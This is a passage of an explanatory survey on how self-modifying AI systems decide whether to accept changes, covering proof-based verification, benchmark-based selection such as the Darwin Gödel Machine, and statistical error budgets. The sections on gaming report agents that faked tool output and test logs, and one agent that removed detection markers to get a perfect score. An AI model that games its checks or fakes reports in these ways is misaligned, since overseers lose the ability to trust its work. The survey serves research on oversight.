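Example B, the retrained neural network, raises a different problem, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that no programmer chose. Some tools can prove properties of neural networks by calculating the range of outputs a network can produce from a given range of inputs.

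A tiny network shows how they work. Its input x lies between −1 and 1. One artificial neuron computes a = max(0, x + 1), another computes b = max(0, x), and the output is a − b. The claim to prove is that the output is never negative:

1. Over the whole range of x, a lies between 0 and 2 and b lies between 0 and 1.
2. From these ranges alone, the output could be as low as 0 − 1 = −1, so the claim remains unproved.
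3. Split the range of x at 0. If x is between −1 and 0, then b is 0 and a is at least 0, so the output is at least 0.
4. If x is between 0 and 1, then a is at least 1 and b is at most 1, so the output is again at least 0.

Splitting works because each neuron behaves more simply within each case. But every neuron that can be off or on may double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Practical tools avoid most of them by calculating tighter ranges first and splitting only where necessary.

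Guy Katz and colleagues published one of the first practical verifiers, Reluplex, in 2017. They applied it to 45 experimental networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Because the inputs were few and each had a clear physical meaning, engineers could write useful specifications covering large ranges of situations.

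Later tools handled far bigger networks by proving much narrower claims. An annual competition for verifiers eventually included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The claims concerned slight changes to particular images, for example that the classifier gives the same answer for one photograph no matter how someone alters a few pixels within set limits. Proving this for 1,000 photographs does not prove it for a photograph unlike any of them.

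Claims about overall accuracy are closer to what an acceptance rule needs for Example B. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved some for small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, whose task was to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove accuracy by trying them all. The researchers used what they had learned about how the networks worked to find shorter proofs, but these generally guaranteed a lower accuracy. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments and an input of 1,000 fragments, there are about 10^4,699 possible inputs, so any proof has to exploit some structure.

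Even a much more powerful verifier would need a specification. To prove that the retrained network in Example B keeps the system's goal, someone has to state what that means as a property of the network's parameters or outputs. Requiring the same outputs as before rules out any improvement. Proving that the reward function is unchanged is easy, since it is ordinary code, but a network can learn to pursue something other than its reward, as in Salib's example of the AI that collected useless keys. A list of forbidden outputs covers only the harms that the designers thought of. A definition based on the network's internal workings would need a reliable way to read its goal from its parameters, and nobody has one. Milawa's fidelity claim works because the original checker gives an exact standard for judging every later one, but there is no such standard for a trained network's goal.

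A designer can instead prove something about the code around the network. Suppose a network controls a water heater, and a short program turns off the power whenever the temperature reaches 60 °C. A proof can show that the program does this whatever the network outputs. Retraining the network doesn't invalidate the proof, so the system can accept Example B on other evidence without risking an overheated tank. The guarantee depends on a working thermometer and switch. The method also requires a harm that a simple program can recognise in time, so it would be hard to use against bad advice.

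### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, proposes extending this kind of guarantee to the most powerful AI systems and argues that only proof can make them controllable. Computers would run a program only if it came with a proof that it met its specification, and special hardware would enforce this rule. AI systems would do most of the work of finding the proofs. People would not have to understand the AI or its proofs, because a checker of a few hundred lines of code can verify a proof of any length.

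Tegmark and Omohundro propose solving the problem of trained networks by replacing them with ordinary code. Developers would train a network, use automated tools to work out what it had learned, and rewrite that knowledge as code. This would turn a change like Example B into one like Example A. The rewriting may be possible when a network has learned a neat procedure, such as a way to add numbers. But a network that recognises faces or writes essays may depend on millions of small regularities, and a program that listed them all could be as hard to specify and verify as the network.

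*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, proposes a broader approach. It combines a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that provides evidence that the AI meets the specification in that model. The evidence can range from a strict proof to a bound on the probability of harm. A proved bound would meet the deductive standard. ARIA, a British government research agency, backed the idea with a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple.

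The world model serves as the axioms, so any such guarantee is only as reliable as the model. If there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerously wrong, improving the model would reduce the risk far more than improving the proof.

Andrew Dickson's central criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) was that proofs apply to symbols, and that models of the physical world are too incomplete to support strong guarantees about the threats people care about most. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a detailed model of its effects on the human body, along with data that nobody has. In his view, better automated proof does not solve this, because finding proofs was never the main difficulty. He added that even with a sound proof about a design, someone would still have to inspect a particular machine to establish that it matches the design.

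The proposals contain partial answers. A cautious world model can allow for many possible responses from the environment instead of predicting the exact one, and the verifier can require safety under all of them. The system can also compare its observations with the model as it runs and hand control to a simpler backup when they disagree, though this helps only if the disagreement appears before the damage is done. The safety specification can cover a limited set of serious harms without trying to express all human values. These measures suit systems with a narrow task, such as controlling a power grid. They help less with a general assistant, because a verifier that required safety under every way people might use its advice would reject most advice.

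By 2026 the approach had advanced furthest on ordinary code. In a benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, models already find most of the Dafny proofs, but they are given a formal specification at the start. Vempaty and colleagues started from plain-language descriptions of small programming tasks, for which a right answer is easy to recognise. Even on these tasks, more than one in ten of the verified programs their method produced failed the hidden tests.

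## Accepting changes on test scores, and how tests fail

The self-modifying systems built so far mostly rely on test scores rather than proofs. They try a change, run a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with an automatic score), and build on whatever scores well.

### Undoing changes that did not pay off

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber's group used an empirical rule of this kind, the success-story algorithm. From time to time, it checks whether reward has come in faster since each change the learning program made to itself. Write R(t) for the total reward up to time t, and c₁, c₂ and so on for the times of the changes still in force, oldest first. *A Comprehensive Overview and Survey of Recent Advances in Meta-Learning* (2020) gives the condition as

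R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(c₁))/(t − c₁) < (R(t) − R(c₂))/(t − c₂) < …

The average reward per step since the first change must exceed the lifetime average, and the average since each later change must exceed the average since the previous change. If this condition fails, the algorithm undoes changes, starting with the newest, until the condition holds.

Suppose a program has earned 90 units by step 100. It changed itself at step 40, when it had 20 units, and again at step 80, when it had 80.

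- Over its lifetime it has earned 90/100 = 0.9 units per step.
- Since step 40 it has earned 70/60 = 1.17 units per step.
- Since step 80 it has earned 10/20 = 0.5 units per step.

The algorithm undoes the second change and keeps the first.

Acceptance is provisional, because every surviving change must pass the same check again later. A change also gets credit for the later changes it makes possible. Schmidhuber describes this in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* as a basis for "learning how to learn". In *Goedel Machines*, he reports that learners of this kind solved a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe. He concedes that the algorithm does not necessarily favour provably optimal changes.

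The algorithm has no comparison run without the change. If a program that sells umbrellas makes a useless change to itself the day before the rainy season starts, reward speeds up and the change survives. Undoing a change restores only the program, so it can't repair damage the change did elsewhere.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the empirical approach to agents built on language models. They thought that most changes to such agents could not in practice be proven beneficial. For example, a new tool for running tests may help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another.

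The system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. The agent's Python code can change, including its prompts, tools and the order of its steps. The language model's parameters and the procedure that stores agents and chooses which to modify next do not change.

Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
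2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a sample of benchmark tasks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

There is no single incumbent. An agent that scores worse than its parent still enters the archive, and its score affects only how often it becomes a parent. For an agent with score α and n working children, the chance of selection is proportional to

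1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that scores 50% and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 30% and has none gets about 0.12, so the system picks it slightly more often.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix real reported problems in Python projects, and in Polyglot it has to solve programming exercises in several languages. To save money, they first tested each new agent on 10 tasks and gave only the better ones more, up to 200 on SWE-bench. The first 60 SWE-bench tasks all came from two projects, Django and Sphinx.

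On SWE-bench, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best later one 50.0%. On a sample of 50 Polyglot tasks, the score went up from 14.0% to 38.0%. Many of the improvements were ordinary engineering, such as letting agents view part of a file, replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest, or make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the first agent scored 14.2%, almost the same as on the sample, but the best agent dropped from 38.0% to 30.7%. Selection probably explains much of this drop. A system that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick an agent that was lucky as well as good, and on 50 tasks the drop amounts to fewer than four. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a held-out test certifies improvement only while the range of candidates the system can reach stays limited.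 A self-modifying system may widen that range itself, and with enough variety some candidate will fit the test by chance.

### Which parts of the design mattered

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system. One kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent. Another used the original agent to write every change, so the system never got better at making changes. The third always modified the agent with the highest score.

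| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, one bad change hampers every later change. The archive also lets the system recover from a drop in score. The best SWE-bench agent descends from two agents, made in rounds 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. A rule that accepted only higher scores would have rejected both and ended that line of descent.

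The comparison is somewhat uneven because a full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while runs without the archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000 each. The Polyglot result was consistent across three full runs, which averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

An improvement made with one language model may not carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the first agent and the best SWE-bench agent. The first scored 19.0% and the best 59.5%. The best Polyglot agent's changes had more than doubled the score with o3-mini, the model the agent evolved with, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet they raised it only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements generalise. The Polyglot result is weak evidence, and it suggests that developers who swap the model should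 retest earlier changes.

Testing an agent on the benchmark it had not evolved on gave better support. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent that evolved on Polyglot.

### Faults in the benchmark

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its tasks were solvable. They added Polyglot partly because language models had probably seen SWE-bench in training.

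In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Of the benchmark's 500 problems, OpenAI examined 138 that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or about one in six of the full set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, also rates the benchmark as flawed.

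These faults do not explain away the rise from 20% to 50%, because the first and last agents used the same frozen model and so had the same memory of the training data. But they do make the rise harder to interpret. A change that helps the model reproduce a memorised fix raises the score without helping on new problems. A faulty test can hide an improvement, because an agent that solves the problem correctly gets no credit.

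### Agents that gamed the measure

With very long inputs, the language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output without using the tool. In one case, it wrote a record of passing tests that it had never run. Sakana AI, which developed the system with university researchers, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later treated such a record as evidence that its code worked.

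Zhang and colleagues then tried to use the system to fix this fault. They added special markers to the record of every real tool call. A model that imitated such a record would tend to copy the markers too, so a marker in its ordinary text was a sign of a faked call. An agent could score up to 2 points per task, the first for avoiding imitation and the second for using tools properly throughout. The markers were part of the agents' own code, and Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to change them. They hid only the checking code.

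After 150 rounds, two agents stood out:

- Agent 96 scored 1.67. Its line had improved the logging of tool use and tried ways to deal with imitation, such as deleting faked output from the text.
- Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the markers, so the check had nothing to find, and the model went on faking tool calls.

An acceptance rule that compares scores would replace agent 96 with agent 114. The researchers caught the problem because the archive kept every change and they read the code. They also found that agents gamed the checks more often when the checking functions were visible to them. Hiding a check therefore reduces gaming, but agent 114 defeated a check whose code it could not see.

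The main experiments carried a similar risk. The model that proposed improvements could read the private tests for the failed task, so it might have suggested writing the answers into the agent. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and changes and found no sign of this.

A related case is Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, which rewrites low-level programs for graphics chips to make them run faster. Import AI (2025) reported that some of its programs were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. These cases fit Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people or programs aim at it.

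### Later systems and company practice

A high score doesn't guarantee that an agent's descendants will do well. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how much its line would improve. Their system therefore pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose two agents and their children have the following results:

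| | Own tests passed | Two children's tests passed | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 24 of 40 | 16 of 80 | 33% |
| Agent B | 16 of 40 | 50 of 80 | 55% |

Agent A has the better score, but the system is more likely to modify agent B. The success-story algorithm, from one of the same researchers, also evaluated changes partly by their consequences.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also runs its tests one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. It chooses its final agent by a cautious estimate of each agent's success rate. If that estimate is the 5th percentile of the agent's likely success rates, an agent that passed all three of its tests ranks below one that passed 55 of 60.

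Wang and colleagues prove that a system could imitate the Gödel machine's decisions if it knew how good the best agent in each line would eventually be. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that the environment resets after every test, and that the Gödel machine's proofs use no resources. In practice, the system can only estimate from tests how good those future agents will be, so it accepts changes without proof that they are improvements. The Huxley-Gödel Machine developed an agent that matched the best officially checked human-designed agents when tested on another selection of SWE-bench tasks with a different model.

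Other successors changed other parts of the design:

- *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents rewrite the procedure that produces modifications, which the Darwin Gödel Machine partly fixed by hand. That earlier design assumed that better coding means better self-modification, an assumption that need not hold for other kinds of work.
- *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share experience. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the weakest of its top five agents scored 58.3%, compared with 56.7% for the best from the Darwin Gödel Machine.
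- Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, changes its own tools while it works on a task. This leaves little time to run a benchmark before a change takes effect.

AI companies keep people in the process. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and later said that people supervise the research work Claude leads. OpenAI likewise says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its "automated research intern" works under human direction.

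### A program that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

Better benchmarks and more careful checks would prevent many of these failures. But Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic rule can prevent every error. Their proof uses a program that does the opposite of whatever the rule predicts.

Give a program a score of 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and a score of 0 otherwise. Let V be an acceptance rule that always halts, and let the incumbent p be a program that outputs 0. Two steps produce a candidate that defeats V:

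1. For any program e, write a new program f(e) that runs V on p and e. If V accepts e, f(e) outputs 0. If V rejects e, f(e) outputs 1. Writing f(e) only requires copying e into a template.
2. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that for any mechanical recipe f, some program q behaves exactly like f(q). This q therefore runs V on itself and does the opposite of what V's verdict calls for.
If V accepts q, it has made a false acceptance, and if it rejects q, it has missed an improvement. The proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some program can score higher than another. Average reward and success on a benchmark both qualify.

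The assumption that V always halts is essential. Without it, a rule for this p could run the candidate and accept it if it outputs 1. The rule would never accept a bad candidate or reject a good one, but it would run forever on a candidate that never halts.

For a single decision, the result also follows from Rice's theorem. Rice proved that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no program that always halts can sort all programs correctly into the two groups. For a fixed p, "scores higher than p" is such a behaviour. The direct proof also shows how to construct a candidate that the rule misjudges. This construction resembles gaming, because the candidate responds to the rule's verdict in a way that makes the verdict wrong.

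### Searching, tossing coins and asking people

Moser and colleagues show that it is also impossible for a rule to always find one improvement when a proposer offers one, a weaker requirement than judging every candidate correctly. This holds even if the search procedure can read the proposer's code.

They construct a proposer whose first candidate is a program q, and whose other candidates are all copies of the incumbent, which scores 0. The program q runs the search procedure on this same proposer. If the search picks q, q outputs 0. Otherwise, it outputs 1.

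- If the search picks q, it has picked a program no better than the incumbent.
- If it picks a copy of the incumbent, it has again picked no improvement.
- If it picks nothing, then q outputs 1, and the search has missed an improvement.

Letting the rule make random choices does not help either. Suppose a rule uses coin tosses and gives the wrong answer at most one time in three for every pair of programs. Since the rule halts for every sequence of tosses, an ordinary program can work through all the sequences and calculate the exact probability of acceptance. If the rule uses three tosses and accepts in six of the eight possible sequences, that probability is 75%. A program that accepts whenever the probability is at least 50% would always be right, which the theorem rules out.

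Keeping the rule secret makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists. A proposer can also learn to predict a secret rule from past decisions. A rule that changes over time has the same weakness, because for each state it can be in, some candidate defeats it.

The theorem doesn't cover a rule that consults a person, since a person is not an always-halting program of the kind it describes. Human review could therefore do better, as it did with agent 114, but this exemption is not evidence that reviewers will catch everything.

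### What time limits restore

Real benchmarks stop a program that runs too long. Suppose the score counts only what a candidate does within T steps, and the proposer may offer at most B candidates, with a time limit for producing each. A search can then run the candidates in turn, each for up to T steps, and return the first that scores higher than the incumbent. This search always halts. It returns a higher-scoring candidate if the proposer offers one, and otherwise returns none.

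The contrary program no longer works, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself. If T is a million steps and B is 100, the search may take 100 million steps. The contrary program runs out of time and scores 0, so the search correctly doesn't select it. The limits may vary from case to case, as long as the rule can calculate them beforehand.

The guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls. Suppose there are six tasks, and the benchmark allows ten minutes for each. The first version solves all six, but takes eleven minutes over every one. Each update solves one more task at once and stops solving one other:

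| Version | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Together, the three updates halve the number of tasks the system solves. A rule that makes no errors about the measured score still accepts all of them, because the loss lies beyond the ten-minute limit. This happens even though nothing in the series refers to itself and no agent tries to cheat.

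The construction proves that such a decline can happen but doesn't show how often it does. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping a short time limit for everyday decisions and occasionally testing again with a longer one. With a twelve-minute limit, version 0 scores 6 and version 3 scores 3, so the decline is obvious. The developer also needs a copy of version 0 to go back to. It is not known how fast the true score can fall if the proposer learns when the longer tests take place.

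### Which error to give up

The theorem shows only that no automatic rule can avoid both false acceptances and missed improvements for all programs. It does not show that self-improvement is impossible or that every automatic rule is unsafe.

A proof requirement keeps the first guarantee and gives up the second. The proposer supplies a proof that the candidate is better, and the rule checks it, which always takes a finite time. If the formal system is sound, the rule never makes a false acceptance. To see that it must miss improvements, let q be a program that outputs 1, so that q is better than p exactly when p does not output 1:

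1. Suppose every true improvement had a proof.
2. Searching through all proofs would then eventually confirm, for any p that does not output 1, that q is better than p.
3. Running p would eventually confirm it for any p that does output 1.
4. Doing both at once would settle the question for every p, and Rice's theorem says that no program can.

So some improvements have no proof. There must be infinitely many of them, because a designer could add any finite number to the axioms.

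A benchmark score gives neither guarantee for the true score. Relying on it can lead to accepting agent 114 or, if a test is faulty, rejecting a correct fix. But it can be used to evaluate changes for which nobody can write the proof, such as Example B, the retrained network.

A well-known reply to Rice's theorem is that a designer doesn't have to judge every possible program. The designer can restrict the system to programs it can understand, much as Steinhardt suggested that an AI could choose modifications that are easy to reason about. For example, if a candidate may differ from the incumbent only in a setting with ten possible values, and every version has a time limit, the rule can test all ten. Moser and colleagues list such restricted languages for updates among the ways to recover guarantees. However, the system can then never adopt a better program outside the permitted set.

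The restriction is a minor drawback for Example A, the faster sorting routine. No general method can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same output. But a programmer can write the new routine so that a proof is easy to find, and the system can reject versions without a proof.

Rice's theorem does not apply to the retrained network in Example B on its own, because a network of fixed size with inputs of limited length always finishes running, and a computer could in principle try every input. Checking the network is still hard because there are so many possible inputs and no agreed specification of a right answer.

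## Accepting changes with a bounded risk of error

A candidate can score well on a benchmark by luck, and a system that tests enough candidates will eventually accept a lucky one. The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues also relies on tests, but it limits the probability of ever making a false acceptance, however many candidates it tests. It does this with an error budget, a total permitted probability of false acceptance that all the tests share.

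### The procedure

Improvement here means a higher average score on a fixed source of tasks, with each score between 0 and 1. Each round has five steps:

1. The system proposes changes by any method. It may screen them on development data, which uses none of the budget.
2. It picks one candidate and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the scoring rule, the way of drawing tasks and the test.
3. It numbers the test and reserves a share of the error budget for it before anyone sees a result.
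4. It runs both versions on freshly drawn tasks. If the candidate passes, the system installs exactly the version it tested. Otherwise the incumbent stays.
5. It records the result and the spending. The next proposals start from whichever version is now running.

A failed or interrupted test still uses up its share of the total allowed risk of error. If the system got that share back, or went back to test 1 whenever it restarted, it could keep testing useless changes until one passed by chance.

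With a total budget of 5%, the kth test can have the share

α_k = 0.05/[k(k + 1)]

The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first K shares add up to 5% × (1 − 1/(K + 1)), which never reaches 5%.

### Why the total stays within the budget

Suppose that each test keeps to its share. This means that, whatever happened earlier, a candidate no better than the incumbent passes test k with probability at most α_k. Wu and colleagues prove that the probability of even one false acceptance, over an unlimited number of tests, is then at most the total budget:

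1. If candidate k is better than the incumbent, accepting it is not a false acceptance. If it is no better, the test accepts it with probability at most α_k. So test k produces a false acceptance with probability at most α_k.
2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Mathematicians call this the union bound.
3. The probability of at least one false acceptance is therefore at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …, which is at most 5%.

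The proof does not require the tests to be independent, which matters because each accepted candidate influences what the system proposes next. But each test must use new tasks drawn after the system has frozen the candidate.

The probability that every accepted change raises the average score is at least 95%. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will accept any changes, and it no longer applies if the scoring rule or the source of tasks changes.

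### A test that anyone may inspect at any time

In an ordinary test, the designer fixes the number of tasks in advance and looks at the result once. Someone who keeps adding tasks until an ordinary 5% test passes will eventually accept even a candidate that wins and loses equally often. Wu and colleagues describe a test that works like a series of bets on the candidate and stays valid however often people look at the results.

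The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fixed fraction λ of its current wealth on each task. Let X be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, X is 1, 0 or −1. Each task multiplies the wealth by 1 + λX. The system accepts the candidate if the wealth ever reaches 1/α.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the bettor's expected wealth never rises above 1. Let q be the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α. A bettor who plans to stop on reaching 1/α has expected wealth of at least q/α. This cannot exceed 1, so q is at most α. This result, Ville's inequality, uses the same kind of mathematics as the martingales that Steinhardt wanted to apply to self-modification.

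In Example B, the retrained network won on 90 tasks and lost on 60. Ties don't change the bettor's wealth, so with λ = 0.2 the bettor ends with 1.2^90 × 0.8^60, or about 20.5. A 5% test requires 20, so the network just passes. If this were the first test under the error budget, however, the network would need 1/0.025 = 40 and would fail.

The coin-toss calculation for the same record gave a probability of about 0.89%. A test based on that calculation, with the number of tasks fixed in advance, would accept the candidate if this were the first test under the budget but reject it if this were the second. Allowing a test to stop early therefore makes it somewhat less able to detect improvements. No other fixed stake would have earned more from this record, but the designer has to choose the stake before seeing the record. The designer can hedge by dividing the initial wealth among several values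 of λ.

### What the evidence costs

Let μ be the true gain in average score, and β the acceptable probability of missing it. For a test with a fixed number of tasks, Wu and colleagues show that it is enough to have slightly more than

n = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

paired comparisons, where ln is the natural logarithm. If μ is 0.01, or one percentage point, and β is 0.1, the budget above gives these figures:

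| Test number | Share of the budget | Paired comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 240,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 370,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 in 10^8 | 630,000 |
| 1 million | 5 in 10^14 | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 5 in 10^20 | 1.3 million |

The number of comparisons a test needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the test's allowed risk of false acceptance, so a test can be trillions of times stricter and need only a few times as much data. A system can therefore test a billion candidates and keep the total risk of false acceptance below 5%. A fixed risk per test would add up to near certainty, as the accumulated-risk argument holds, but the system can lower the risk per test to keep the total small.

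A designer who knows the number of tests in advance can divide the error budget equally among them. For a million tests, each then needs about 630,000 comparisons.

The size of the gain has a far larger effect on the number of comparisons needed. Detecting a gain of 0.1 points takes a hundred times as many comparisons as detecting a gain of one point, or about 100 million at the millionth test. The formula is conservative, and a test that accounts for ties may need much less data, but these numbers are large for coding agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, tested its agents on at most 200 SWE-bench tasks.

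### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues tried several acceptance rules on a problem small enough for them to know the right answers. The system estimated 36 integrals, or areas under curves, by dividing each into between 8 and 64 intervals. Its score was the share of estimates within a given tolerance. Each run began with 16 intervals and had 40 rounds, in which the system considered moving to a nearby setting. Every rule that accepted changes first screened each candidate on eight tasks. With a tolerance of 10^−3, 2,000 runs of each rule gave these results:

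| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a separate 5% test each time | None observed | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test under the error budget | None observed | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | None | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirming each candidate under the error budget prevented the errors but took 8.9 times as many comparisons. The budget brought no visible benefit, since separate 5% tests did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons. Seeing no errors in 2,000 runs is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.19%. Screening alone finished less than two points behind, probably because later rounds could undo a bad change. With a stricter tolerance of 10^−4, screening alone made no errors and reached the same final score as the other two rules that accepted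 changes.

In a simulation with randomly generated candidates, between 3.35% and 3.95% of runs with separate 5% tests contained a false acceptance, compared with 0.15% to 0.2% of runs under the budget. But almost all the errors that the budget prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, and separate tests accepted a harmful change in at most one run in 2,000. The budget also led to fewer real improvements being accepted when the largest available gain was 0.10, with 0.32 per run compared with 1.30 under separate tests.

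The budget was only part of the problem. The stake of λ = 0.2 was slightly too large for a gain of 0.10, so the bettor's wealth tended to shrink even when the candidate was better. Each test also stopped after 512 comparisons, but by the formula, the tenth test needed about 3,700. With 512 comparisons, even the best possible test would have detected a gain of 0.10 less than 15% of the time at the tenth test.

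Wu and colleagues also ran the full procedure on a real network that sorts photographs into 100 categories, using a set of images called ImageNet-100. The system trained three versions of the network at different learning rates, chose the best on development images, and compared it with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool:

- In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent on 954. The system accepted the candidate, which was 11.9 points more accurate.
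- In the second round, the best new candidate was 0.43 points ahead on the development images. On the confirmation draws it won 401 times and lost 405 times, and the system rejected it.

Each confirmation test took about half a minute, compared with four hours of training. The accepted change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4% on a final set of images not used in any decision. The rejected candidate was only 0.04 points better than its parent on the same images. Separate 5% tests would have led to the same two decisions, so this run shows that the procedure works in practice but not that an error budget helps.

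The guarantee covers accuracy on the pool of about 50,000 images, not on photographs in general. A system that repeatedly got feedback from the same pool could learn the peculiarities of those images.

Wu and colleagues no longer count some of their older results as confirmed improvements. In one of these, 25 paired runs on another image set gave an average gain of 2.35 points, but the lower confidence bound on the gain was about −80 points.

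### How acceptances can dry up

If the shares of the budget shrink and no test may use more than a fixed amount of data, the system will eventually stop accepting changes. Suppose that no test result is more than C times as likely for a real improvement as for a useless candidate. If the kth test passes a useless candidate with probability at most α_k, its share of the budget, then it passes a real improvement with probability at most C × α_k. The shares add up to at most 5%, so the expected number of acceptances over all tests is at most C × 5%, which is finite.

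This does not predict when the last acceptance will come. For 512 win-or-loss comparisons, C can be as large as 2^512. A designer can avoid the problem by letting later tests use more data. In the table, even the billionth test has a 90% chance of accepting a one-point gain.

The possible gains shrink as a system approaches a perfect score. If its average score is already 0.999 out of 1, no change can raise it by more than 0.001. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that, whatever test the designer uses, the expected number of evaluations needed to confirm a gain grows in the worst case at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the distance from a perfect score.

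Cai and colleagues study agents that change their prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. They also add up the error bounds of all the tests to get a guarantee for a whole run. One of their rules lets a candidate change the results on tasks that the incumbent already solves, up to a limit, and counts the full limit as a possible loss. Suppose the limit is 5 points and measurement error adds another 2. Once an agent solves more than about 93% of its tasks, no new version can pass, because fixing every remaining failure would gain less than the 7 points needed. A second rule removes this particular ceiling by measuring each candidate's actual loss.

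In Cai and colleagues' experiment, agents produced 288 candidate changes for solving data-science problems. The original tests used 48 tasks for each group of candidates and approved only two candidates. When the researchers ran the candidates again on other tasks, between 26% and 39% appeared to meet the required standard, depending on how the agents had generated them. These percentages are rough, since the one for the best method could be anywhere from 14% to 65%, but one rejected candidate held up under closer analysis. In the original tests, it seemed to gain 14.6 points from tasks the old version failed, but with so few tasks the cautious estimate was 3.8, below the required 5.

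*PACE* (2026) tests each candidate separately at a fixed error rate instead of limiting the risk of error over a whole run. A stricter version that corrected for the number of rounds sometimes missed the real improvement. But tests with a 5% chance of accepting a useless candidate can accept about 50 out of a thousand.

### Small losses that each pass the test

Some rules accept a candidate that is slightly worse in one respect if it is better in another. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies such rules for software that helps doctors make diagnoses. American regulators had only approved versions that stayed fixed after approval, but in 2019 they proposed letting companies install updates under a procedure agreed in advance.

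ContaCT, a product that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, detected 87% of blockages and correctly cleared 89% of scans without one. Suppose a rule allows an update to reduce either figure by up to one point if it improves the other. Ten updates that each lose 0.9 points of detection and gain 0.1 points on clear scans would all satisfy the rule, but together they would reduce detection to 78%.

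Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, it happened regularly when each update only had to pass a fixed test against the latest approved version or the original one. They designed two policies that also limit the number or proportion of bad approvals over time. These kept the decline under control and still approved most of the useful updates. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a strict gain over the current version, but only in a single score, so results can still get worse for some patients while the average improves.

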